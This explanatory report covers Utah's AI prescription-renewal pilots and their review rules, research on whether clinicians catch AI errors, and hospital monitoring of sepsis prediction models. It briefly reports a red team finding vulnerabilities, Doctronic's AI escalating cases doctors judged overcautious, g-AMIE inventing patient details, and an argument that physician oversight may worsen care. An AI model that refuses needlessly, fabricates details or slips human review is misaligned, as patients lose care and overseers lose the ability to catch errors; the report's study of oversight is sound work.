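On 6 May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a better answer to the clinical objection. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the AI with the way renewals usually happen. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of renewal requests without looking closely at recent tests. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can give an emergency refill based on dispensing records. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and researchers associate missed medication with about 125,000 American deaths a year. This is a fair challenge to the board, whose letter compared the AI with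 a careful reassessment that many refills never get.

However, the memo concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, the kind of illness Doctronic renews prescriptions for. Dispensing records show which drugs patients collected, but not their kidney function, their blood pressure or whether a hospital stopped one of the drugs last month. The office considered requiring patients to either share their medical records or have a free video appointment. It instead recommended that Doctronic offer both and record patients' reasons if they declined, because a strict rule would shut out many of the people the pilot was meant to help.

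Federal regulators did not step in, and in July the Associated Press reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to (*Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). Bressman (2026) argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that Doctronic's system meets the FDA's definition of a medical device, while Utah and the company maintain that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

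### The early results

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its system and its doctors above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

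In May the state released results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who judged this appropriate in 69% of them and overcautious in 31%. Overall, the first doctor agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases.

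The state also reported a figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors thought appropriate. The second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first wanted more information. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor approved 91, and the second would have approved about six of the other nine.

This procedure could only raise the figure. Nobody reports a second review of the 91 renewals that the first doctor approved, and another doctor might have found some that should have waited. The procedure also can't support the claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. To show that, two doctors would have to judge the same ordinary cases independently, not just the disputed ones.

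The reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small without giving a number. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the doctor might approve the renewal without knowing about it, and the case would count as agreement. The American College of Physicians (2026), a professional association with 163,000 members, argued in a June letter to the board that agreement rates alone do not show that a system is safe to work independently, and that an evaluation should also look for significant problems the system misses. It urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence supported them.

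The state's slides list an independent evaluation as "initiated", but the late-October version of the office's FAQ gives no results from it. Until results appear, the main evidence for reducing doctors' review comes from doctors connected with the company that wants to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals in light of the overcautious cases. The office welcomed the system's caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

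The state set a stricter test for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with the AI on over 98% of the first 250 requests, which a doctor reviews before the prescription goes out, and on over 99% of the next 1,000, which a doctor reviews afterwards. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would mean about 22 disagreements in 250, and even its 97% would fall short, if Legion's doctors count a request for more information as a disagreement. Legion's system must also stop and call a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, and it cannot renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics.

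### What changed after the dispute

The board did not get the suspension it sought, but its members' objections changed the pilot. The May memo addressed concerns about particular drugs that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised in public. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the system would have to ask about signs of bleeding and any recent use of aspirin or similar painkillers. Patients on these drugs would also need to see a doctor at around 90 days. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, the memo proposed requiring a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

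These proposals fit poorly with the memo's argument that access to medical records need not be compulsory because the approved list already left out the drugs for which records matter most. Licensed clinicians chosen by the state had reviewed that list before launch and recommended several removals, but flecainide was still on it afterwards. Practitioners on the boards saw a risk that these reviewers had let through.

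By October the office had removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, from Doctronic's list. It had also changed the rule for leaving phase one. The original rule required 250 cases in total for about 190 drugs, an average of little more than one each, so the AI might have started renewing some drugs without review before a doctor had checked any of their renewals. Each group of medications now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own and the office's approval. This is a large improvement, but 250 cases can still miss a rare and serious error.

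The memo also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals. Its FAQ now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must self-insure or buy cover for harm caused by the AI.

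The board set up an AI working group, which meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals before approval. The office also recruited an outside advisory network of clinicians, researchers and policy experts. TechTarget reported that one member, Stanford health policy and law professor Michelle Mello, had warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny applied at the start.

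The programme has also grown. In October the state approved three more pilots, and Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that they could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. One is for further prescription refills and another, from Expect Fitness, is for pelvic floor therapy. The third lets an AI from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Nolla's AI diagnoses the patient and chooses the treatment itself, whereas Doctronic's can only continue a treatment that a clinician chose.

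| Pilot | What the AI may do | Doctors' review before the prescription goes out | Doctors' review afterwards | Agreement rate required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew common long-term drugs | First 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% of renewals a month | No figure in the original benchmarks |
| Legion Health | Renew certain psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then a monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
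| Nolla Health | Diagnose milder acne in adults and prescribe treatments for the skin | Every prescription, by two doctors, over hundreds of cases | Weekly reviews, then at least 10% a month | At least 95%, with no missed safety stop |

Nolla's required agreement rate is lower than Legion's, even though its AI makes a bigger decision. The state can defend this because an unsuitable acne cream does less harm than an unsuitable psychiatric drug, and two doctors check each prescription at the start. After a severe adverse event, Nolla must also tell regulators within 24 hours and return to full review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that outside evaluators arrived with the October pilots, and the office says they will vet new proposals from now on.

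It is unclear whether Doctronic's own pilot is still running. The 12-month term ended on 24 October 2026, and the FAQ current on that date still described any continuation as the office's decision.

### The board and the five tests

The board's authority has barely changed. The AI office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the licensing division can refuse to sign one, but the board can do neither. The division's promise to Doctronic also weakened ordinary discipline, because a complaint against a named prescriber is of little use to the board if the division has agreed not to act on it. The working group lets the board comment while a proposal is still easy to change, and applicants must revise their plans in response to the reviewers' combined comments. But the office and the division can approve the pilot even if the board still objects.

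The board's access to information has improved the most. The board says it had none before the pilot launched. The department has since invited it to review the pilot's data, "specifically looking at AI-to-physician concordance rates and escalation metrics". Those figures are useful, but they come from the company's reports and won't show cases in which the AI and the reviewing doctor both missed the same problem. To find such cases, the board would need patient records and information about what happened to the patients afterwards.

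The objection to flecainide is good evidence that practising clinicians can find faults in an AI system's rules without knowing much about AI. The board's chair is a pharmacist as well as a doctor, which probably helps when reviewing a list of drugs. But nothing in the dispute suggests that the board could have found the vulnerabilities the outside testers found, so it would have to rely on others to find those.

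The board showed its independence when most of its members publicly opposed the department they advise. The AI office is in a more awkward position, because its official aims include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public. But the board has its own interest, because its members belong to the professions that would lose the work of handling refills. Its letter described refills as "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners".

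The board's biggest difficulty may now be capacity. In its slides, the state asks the board to help evaluate about 40 new pilot proposals. At one a month, this would take more than three years, longer than the state can let any single pilot run.

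## Do clinicians catch the mistakes of the AI they check?

Doctronic's pilot in Utah began with a doctor reading every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. This protects patients only if the doctor notices when the AI is wrong, and agreement rates like those Utah published can't show this. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that human review of AI assumes reviewers are effective and consistent, which is not always true. Hospitals have long dealt with a simpler version of the problem in drug alerts. More recently, researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong AI advice and counted how many followed it.

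### Why doctors ignore drug alerts

When a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin, the hospital's ordering software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and kidney function. If the order breaks one of the software's rules, an alert appears on her screen. She can change the order, or override the alert and let the order go through, usually by picking a reason from a list.

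Doctors override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an average override rate of 79.8% for warnings that two drugs interact.

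Many overrides are good decisions. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists and doctors checked the records afterwards and judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Overrides of allergy alerts were the most likely to be appropriate, often because the patient had already taken the drug without harm. Overrides of kidney warnings were more worrying, with as few as 27% appropriate in one study. The most common reason doctors gave for an override was "will monitor", which doesn't show whether anyone monitored the patient. Only five of the 23 studies examined harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

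False alarms explain much of this behaviour. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers checked 382 alerts against patients' medical records and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The study covered only the 20 drugs whose alerts doctors overrode most often, so the figure is too low for alerts in general. But for those drugs, a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right 93% of the time. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes the resulting behaviour as a kind of automatism, in which doctors override alerts out of habit and dismiss the true ones along with the false.

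Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for the causes of alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. For each additional reminder per visit, they became 30% less likely to accept a reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of new reminders did not fall over the months. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, which left almost no room for a further decline. The number and repetition of alerts therefore seem to matter more than caseload or time, although the study was observational and cannot prove this.

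Hospitals can make alerts harder to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped about 1%. The hospital kept the mandatory level for the most serious problems, so doctors may have had better reasons to comply. But a mandatory alert probably works mainly by taking the choice away from the doctor, which doesn't improve her ability to tell good warnings from bad ones.

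An alert checks a decision that the doctor has made, and the usual failure is that she ignores a correct one. When a language model drafts a diagnosis, the doctor does the checking, and the danger is that she accepts a wrong draft. Experience may produce both failures, because a doctor who sees mostly false alarms learns to dismiss alerts, and one who sees mostly sound drafts learns to approve them.

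### What happens when the advice is wrong

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade each on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers made the suggestions correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

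With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly. With wrong ones, the inexperienced got 19.8% right, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%, so even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestions. The ten correct suggestions at the start also encouraged the radiologists to trust the system, though a good commercial product would do the same over a much longer period.

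In a later experiment, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when an AI failed to flag a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the cancer less often and for less time on those images, which may help explain why they missed more cancers. They may never have formed an opinion of their own to compare with the AI's.

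Better training is an obvious remedy, and a randomised trial in Pakistan tested doctors who had received it. The trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026), recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations as ChatGPT wrote them. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

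Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on a scale covering diagnosis, reasoning and proposed next steps. Those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. These averages cover all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three with errors, the score on those three fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

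A large problem remained after 20 hours of training, even though the physicians in the trial were free to ignore the AI and received bad advice in half of their cases, which should have made them suspicious. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

### Tracing 92 errors

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded physicians' answers before and after they saw the AI's, so each AI error can be traced to its effect on the physician's final answer. They gave 16 multiple-choice questions to each of 46 physicians from 21 countries who treat skin conditions. The AI, called CORA, searches medical guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answer. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and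 the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to keep or change their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help, and only one of the 46 did worse with it than without. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question twice.

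The physicians were much less effective overseers. The paper's counts imply that CORA gave a wrong answer in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that the physician ended with the right answer in only 31 of those, about a third. In 44 of the 92, the physician's initial answer was also wrong, and the final answer was wrong every time. In the other 48, the physician started with the right answer but switched to a wrong one in 17.

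Automation bias therefore explains less of the failure than the tendency of physicians and CORA to get the same questions wrong. Physicians working alone missed 48% of the questions that CORA missed, but only 27% of those it answered correctly. Even a sceptical reviewer can't be counted on to protect the patient if she doesn't know the answer. Chanda and colleagues report that physicians resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time, but that figure covers only the 48 decisions in which they already knew the answer.

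### Why citations can make things worse

In this experiment, citations helped the doctor when CORA was right but harmed her when it was wrong. They had seemed like a good safeguard because they let her check the AI's claim against a source.

| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA's answer | At least one citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: she switched to the right answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
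| CORA wrong, physician right at first: she kept her right answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

The physicians had good reason to rely on citations. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But a passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact that would settle the question. A physician who checks a wrong answer against such a passage comes away more confident in it than if CORA had cited nothing.

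The bottom row of the table covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and some may have called a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. An experiment that varied the citations and the correctness of the answers separately would settle this.

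The result is still a problem for the American exemption for clinical decision support whose basis a professional can review. Citations are the natural way to meet that condition, but they can make professionals more likely to follow the software's wrong recommendations.

### How g-AMIE organises the review

Google's researchers have tried to design a consultation around a doctor's approval. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of Google's diagnostic chatbot that questions patients but may not give them individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or treatment recommendation for that patient.

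g-AMIE first asks the patient by text about her symptoms, medical history and medication. It forms a list of possible diagnoses without revealing it, and asks further questions to tell them apart. It then summarises what she has said and lets her correct it. A second AI program checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains individual advice. If the patient asks whether she might have cancer, g-AMIE tells her that it can't discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor will review the conversation.

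The system then writes a note in SOAP, a format doctors already use. The note sets out what the patient reported (subjective), any measurements or test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the proposed tests and treatment (plan). The system also drafts a message to the patient.

A primary care doctor then opens the case when she has time. Her screen shows the full conversation, the note and the draft message. She can edit the note and the message, and then either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. No diagnosis reaches the patient until she has approved it. She reviews every output but doesn't have to be present during the conversation.

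Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Each actor played the same scenario once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE. Experienced doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and a separate panel of doctors rated the results.

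When collecting information, g-AMIE covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenario writers thought worth asking about, while the two human groups covered 40.0% and 51.7%. Its first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, and neither human group exceeded 63.3%. The comparison is probably unfair to the clinicians, since they had no training in this unusual way of working and doctors are used to giving advice as they talk.

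The reviewing doctors approved g-AMIE's message in 93.3% of scenarios, sometimes after editing it. Reviewing took them about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken doctors in an earlier Google study. That saving is modest, given that g-AMIE had already done the interview and written the note. Reviewers said the work took considerable effort, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

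The reviewing doctor's edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in only about four of 60 scenarios (6.7%) and made it worse in about 13 (21.7%). The panel judged the doctor's overall decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios. When it judged a decision inappropriate, the reason was usually that she had not edited the note as the panel thought she should. Decisions were even worse when human clinicians had done the interview, so g-AMIE was not the main cause of the poor decisions.

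Part of this may be disagreement about what makes a good note. Some reviewers edited with billing or the next doctor in mind, and many of their changes only made g-AMIE's notes shorter. g-AMIE sometimes invented details or recalled them incorrectly, about as often as the human clinicians did. In one case it missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected details of this kind. The transcript was on the same screen as the note, so reviewers could compare the two. Reviewers had no such reference for the diagnosis, and they couldn't question the patient without sending the case back for another consultation.

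### Does it help to decide first?

A doctor who commits to her own answer before seeing the AI's at least has something to compare it with. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (*Complementary Vulnerabilities*, 2026) recommend that hospitals require this in every case. They argue that a second check reduces errors only if the two checkers fail on different cases, and that a doctor who reads the AI's answer first starts to fail on the same cases as the AI.

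The reasoning is sound, but there is little direct evidence that the rule works. Every physician in the CORA experiment answered first, and about a third of those who were right still dropped their answer when CORA contradicted it. The experiment had no group in which the AI went first, so it can't show whether answering first helped. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2026 randomised trial that tried both orders. Doctors who worked with an AI made better diagnoses than those with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone.

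Amoei and colleagues report a later analysis of 58 cases from that trial. The AI repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. A doctor who types in her own diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may therefore get her own opinion back. She would do better to record her judgement where the AI can't read it, and compare it with the AI's answer afterwards.

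Telling doctors to think harder is not a promising substitute. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial in which medical students were taught cognitive forcing, which means stopping to question their first impression. The training did not reduce their diagnostic errors.

Deciding first also can't help with cases that both the clinician and the AI get wrong. Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to measure this overlap before it adopts a tool, by having its clinicians and the AI work separately on the same cases. In their made-up example of 1,000 cases, clinicians get 9.5% wrong and the AI 7.5%. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 0.7% of cases, but in the example both are wrong on 1.5%, which is one in five of the AI's errors.

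Such an audit takes a lot of work. Amoei and colleagues propose a strict limit of 20% more joint errors than expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, even a clinician and an AI whose errors were unrelated would have only a 3% chance of passing an audit of 1,000 cases, and a 60% chance with 20,000, because joint errors are so rare that small samples can't measure them well. Few hospitals can have experts establish the right answer in 20,000 cases, let alone do so again whenever the vendor updates the model.

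A doctor who works out her own diagnosis in every case does most of the work of a consultation, so she would lose much of the time that g-AMIE saves. Amoei and colleagues would also send disagreements to a second clinician, about 140 of the 1,000 cases in their example.

### AI that checks the clinician

In the largest of these trials, which took place in working clinics, the AI checked the clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at Penda Health, a network of busy primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, runs a language model in the background of the electronic record and responds at set points in the visit, such as when the clinician enters a diagnosis or treatment.

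The researchers gave the tool to some clinicians and not to others. Independent physicians then read the notes, with patients' identities removed, and found meaningfully fewer clinical errors among the clinicians who had the tool. Several of the researchers work with Penda, but because the study used independent ratings and real patients, it is stronger evidence of a practical benefit than any set of written cases.

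The Nairobi study tests a different arrangement, however, in which the clinician examines the patient and reaches a decision, and the AI looks for mistakes in it. The error counts measure the clinician and the tool together, so they can't show how often clinicians rejected a bad suggestion. The design does avoid some of the problems in the mammography experiments, because the clinician forms a view before the AI comments. The main risk, as with drug alerts, is that clinicians will learn to ignore AI Consult if it interrupts too often over trivial matters.

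Penda's arrangement also needs a clinician at every visit, so it can't replace the review in a pilot like Doctronic's.

### When review reduces errors and when it adds them

A reviewer can fail in two ways, by missing an AI error or by changing an output that was right. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors, and she wrongly changes a share *w* of the correct outputs. The share of cases that are still wrong after review is then:

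*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first term counts the AI errors the reviewer misses, and the second counts the errors she introduces. Suppose a pharmacist catches 65% of a chatbot's errors and introduces errors into 2% of its correct replies. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, she misses errors in 1.75% of cases and adds them in 1.9%, so her review lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.65%. If the chatbot improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, she misses errors in 0.35% of cases and adds them in 1.98%. Her review then raises the error rate from 1% to 2.33%, even though she works just as carefully as before.

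Review reduces errors only if the AI's error rate, *e*, is greater than *w*/(*w* + *c*). For this pharmacist, the break-even rate is about 3%. A catch rate of 65% is also generous, since the physicians in the CORA experiment caught only 34% of all the AI's errors.

| AI error rate before review | After review, if the reviewer catches 65% | After review, if the reviewer catches 34% |
|---|---|---|
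| 10% | 5.3% | 8.4% |
| 5% | 3.65% | 5.2% |
| 3% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

*Both columns assume that the reviewer wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs.*

The same formula applies to the CORA experiment. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions. When CORA was right, the physicians still ended with a wrong answer in about 10% of cases, mostly because they stuck to their own first answer. Their final error rate was 17.4%, so on these questions CORA's answers were more accurate than the physicians' final ones. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, a fairly weak model. Chanda and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on a larger set of such questions, and it was wrong only about 7% of the time.

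Other trials had similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. Bokov and colleagues report that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' performance, although GPT-4 did very well by itself. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 meta-analysis in which teams of clinicians and language models did not reliably outperform the better of the two working alone. Medical Economics reports on an essay in the medical journal JAMA which concludes that once AI is consistently better than physicians, physician oversight may make care worse.

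This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. In nearly all of these experiments, the case was already written up with the facts needed to solve it. A doctor in a clinic can notice that a patient is short of breath or find out that he stopped taking his tablets, while an AI working from a form or a dispensing record may not have either fact. Most of the experiments tested only whether reviewers caught errors by rereading the same page, and a reviewer who can gather new information has a better chance of catching them.

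The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. At an AI error rate of 1%, the pharmacist in the example introduces about three errors for every one she catches. If she catches dangerous drug interactions and the errors she introduces are needless phone calls to a doctor, her review is still well worth having. It is worthwhile as long as the errors she catches are, on average, at least about three times as harmful as the ones she introduces.

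In practice *c* will fall below 65% as the AI improves. The easy mistakes are likely to disappear first, leaving those that also look right to a professional. The reviewer also sees errors less often, so she has less reason to expect one. But *w* may fall too as she learns to leave good outputs alone. A reviewer who approves everything has a *c* and *w* of zero and an agreement rate of 100%.

A clinic therefore needs to measure *c* and *w* for its own reviewers. To estimate *c*, it could insert known errors into a small share of the drafts, as the researchers in Pakistan did, and count how many the reviewers correct, as long as someone removes the errors they miss before the drafts reach a patient. To estimate *w*, it could ask a second clinician to judge a sample of the reviewers' changes without knowing which version came from the AI.

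## Can hospitals' clinical committees monitor AI over time?

A hospital committee can use every patient's records to work out how often an AI tool fails, which no single clinician can do. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that two-thirds of American hospitals with predictive AI had made a dedicated committee or task force accountable for evaluating it. Predictive AI here means software that estimates risks, such as a patient's risk of falling or missing an appointment.

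### What a committee does

Suppose a vendor offers a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The committee asks how the vendor tested it and on which patients. It then runs the program on real patients without showing staff the scores. After a few months, the committee compares the scores with what happened to the patients. If the results are good enough, it decides which score should trigger an alert and who should receive it.

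After launch, the committee tracks missed cases and false alarms, checks whether the program does worse for some groups of patients, and repeats the test when the vendor releases a new version. It can raise the alert threshold, limit the program to certain wards or switch it off. Hospitals do withdraw AI. Mahaska Health in Iowa dropped stand-alone AI pilots that had not been proven in real clinical work, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*.

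The economist Alon Bergman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that hospitals should insist on testing AI systems locally. His example was the Epic Sepsis Model.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It flagged 18% of all stays, and by these counts only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

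The model's AUROC was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of giving a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1. The model was most useful when it flagged patients whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, but it did this for only 183 patients.

A doctor on the ward would have noticed the software's false alarms but probably not the sepsis cases it missed, because a missed case produces no alert. When she treats a patient for sepsis, she has no reason to check whether the software had issued an alert. To find the missed cases, someone has to list every patient who had sepsis and look up their earlier scores.

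The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The doctor would then receive a correct alert that contained no new information.

Epic disputed the findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports the company's objection that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before launch. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers replied that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Both arguments support local testing, since each hospital has to do its own tuning and choose its own definition of sepsis.

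In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. It did better than the first version at all four.

| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
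|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital can't copy another hospital's alert threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and Emory would have had many more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14. Even with the right threshold, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours.

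The 60% figure is also favorable to the model. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour, before a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who already met the sepsis criteria by then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases.

Many hospitals were slow to switch to the second version. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

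### Testing before launch

A tool is harder to test once staff rely on it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. The model's prediction may then count as correct in a case that its own alert helped to define. The four health systems couldn't avoid this problem by hiding the alerts, because they depended on those alerts for patient care.

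Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, tested the second version silently before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe the test, which covered 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same patients and found 2,366 cases with the strictest and 5,832 with the broadest. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. Choosing between definitions is a clinical decision that a committee of data scientists alone would be poorly placed to make.

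Dutta and colleagues then looked only at scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, which usually means the doctor already suspects sepsis. With the broadest definition, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues found a much smaller drop in a similar comparison, so it's unclear how often the model flags sepsis before the doctor suspects it. Neither study shows whether the alerts save lives.

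### Which hospitals test their AI

In a 2024 American Hospital Association survey, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on their own patients, and 74% had tested some for bias. Fewer hospitals had tested most of their models. These figures, reported by Chang and colleagues, are the newest published national results on local testing.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias | Monitored all or most after launch |
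|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |

This is an improvement on 2023, when 63% had tested all or most models for accuracy and 44% for bias. But hospitals reported on themselves, only about half of them responded, and the survey didn't define what counted as an adequate test. At 21% of the hospitals, the person who filled in the survey, typically the chief information officer, didn't know whether anyone had tested the models for bias.

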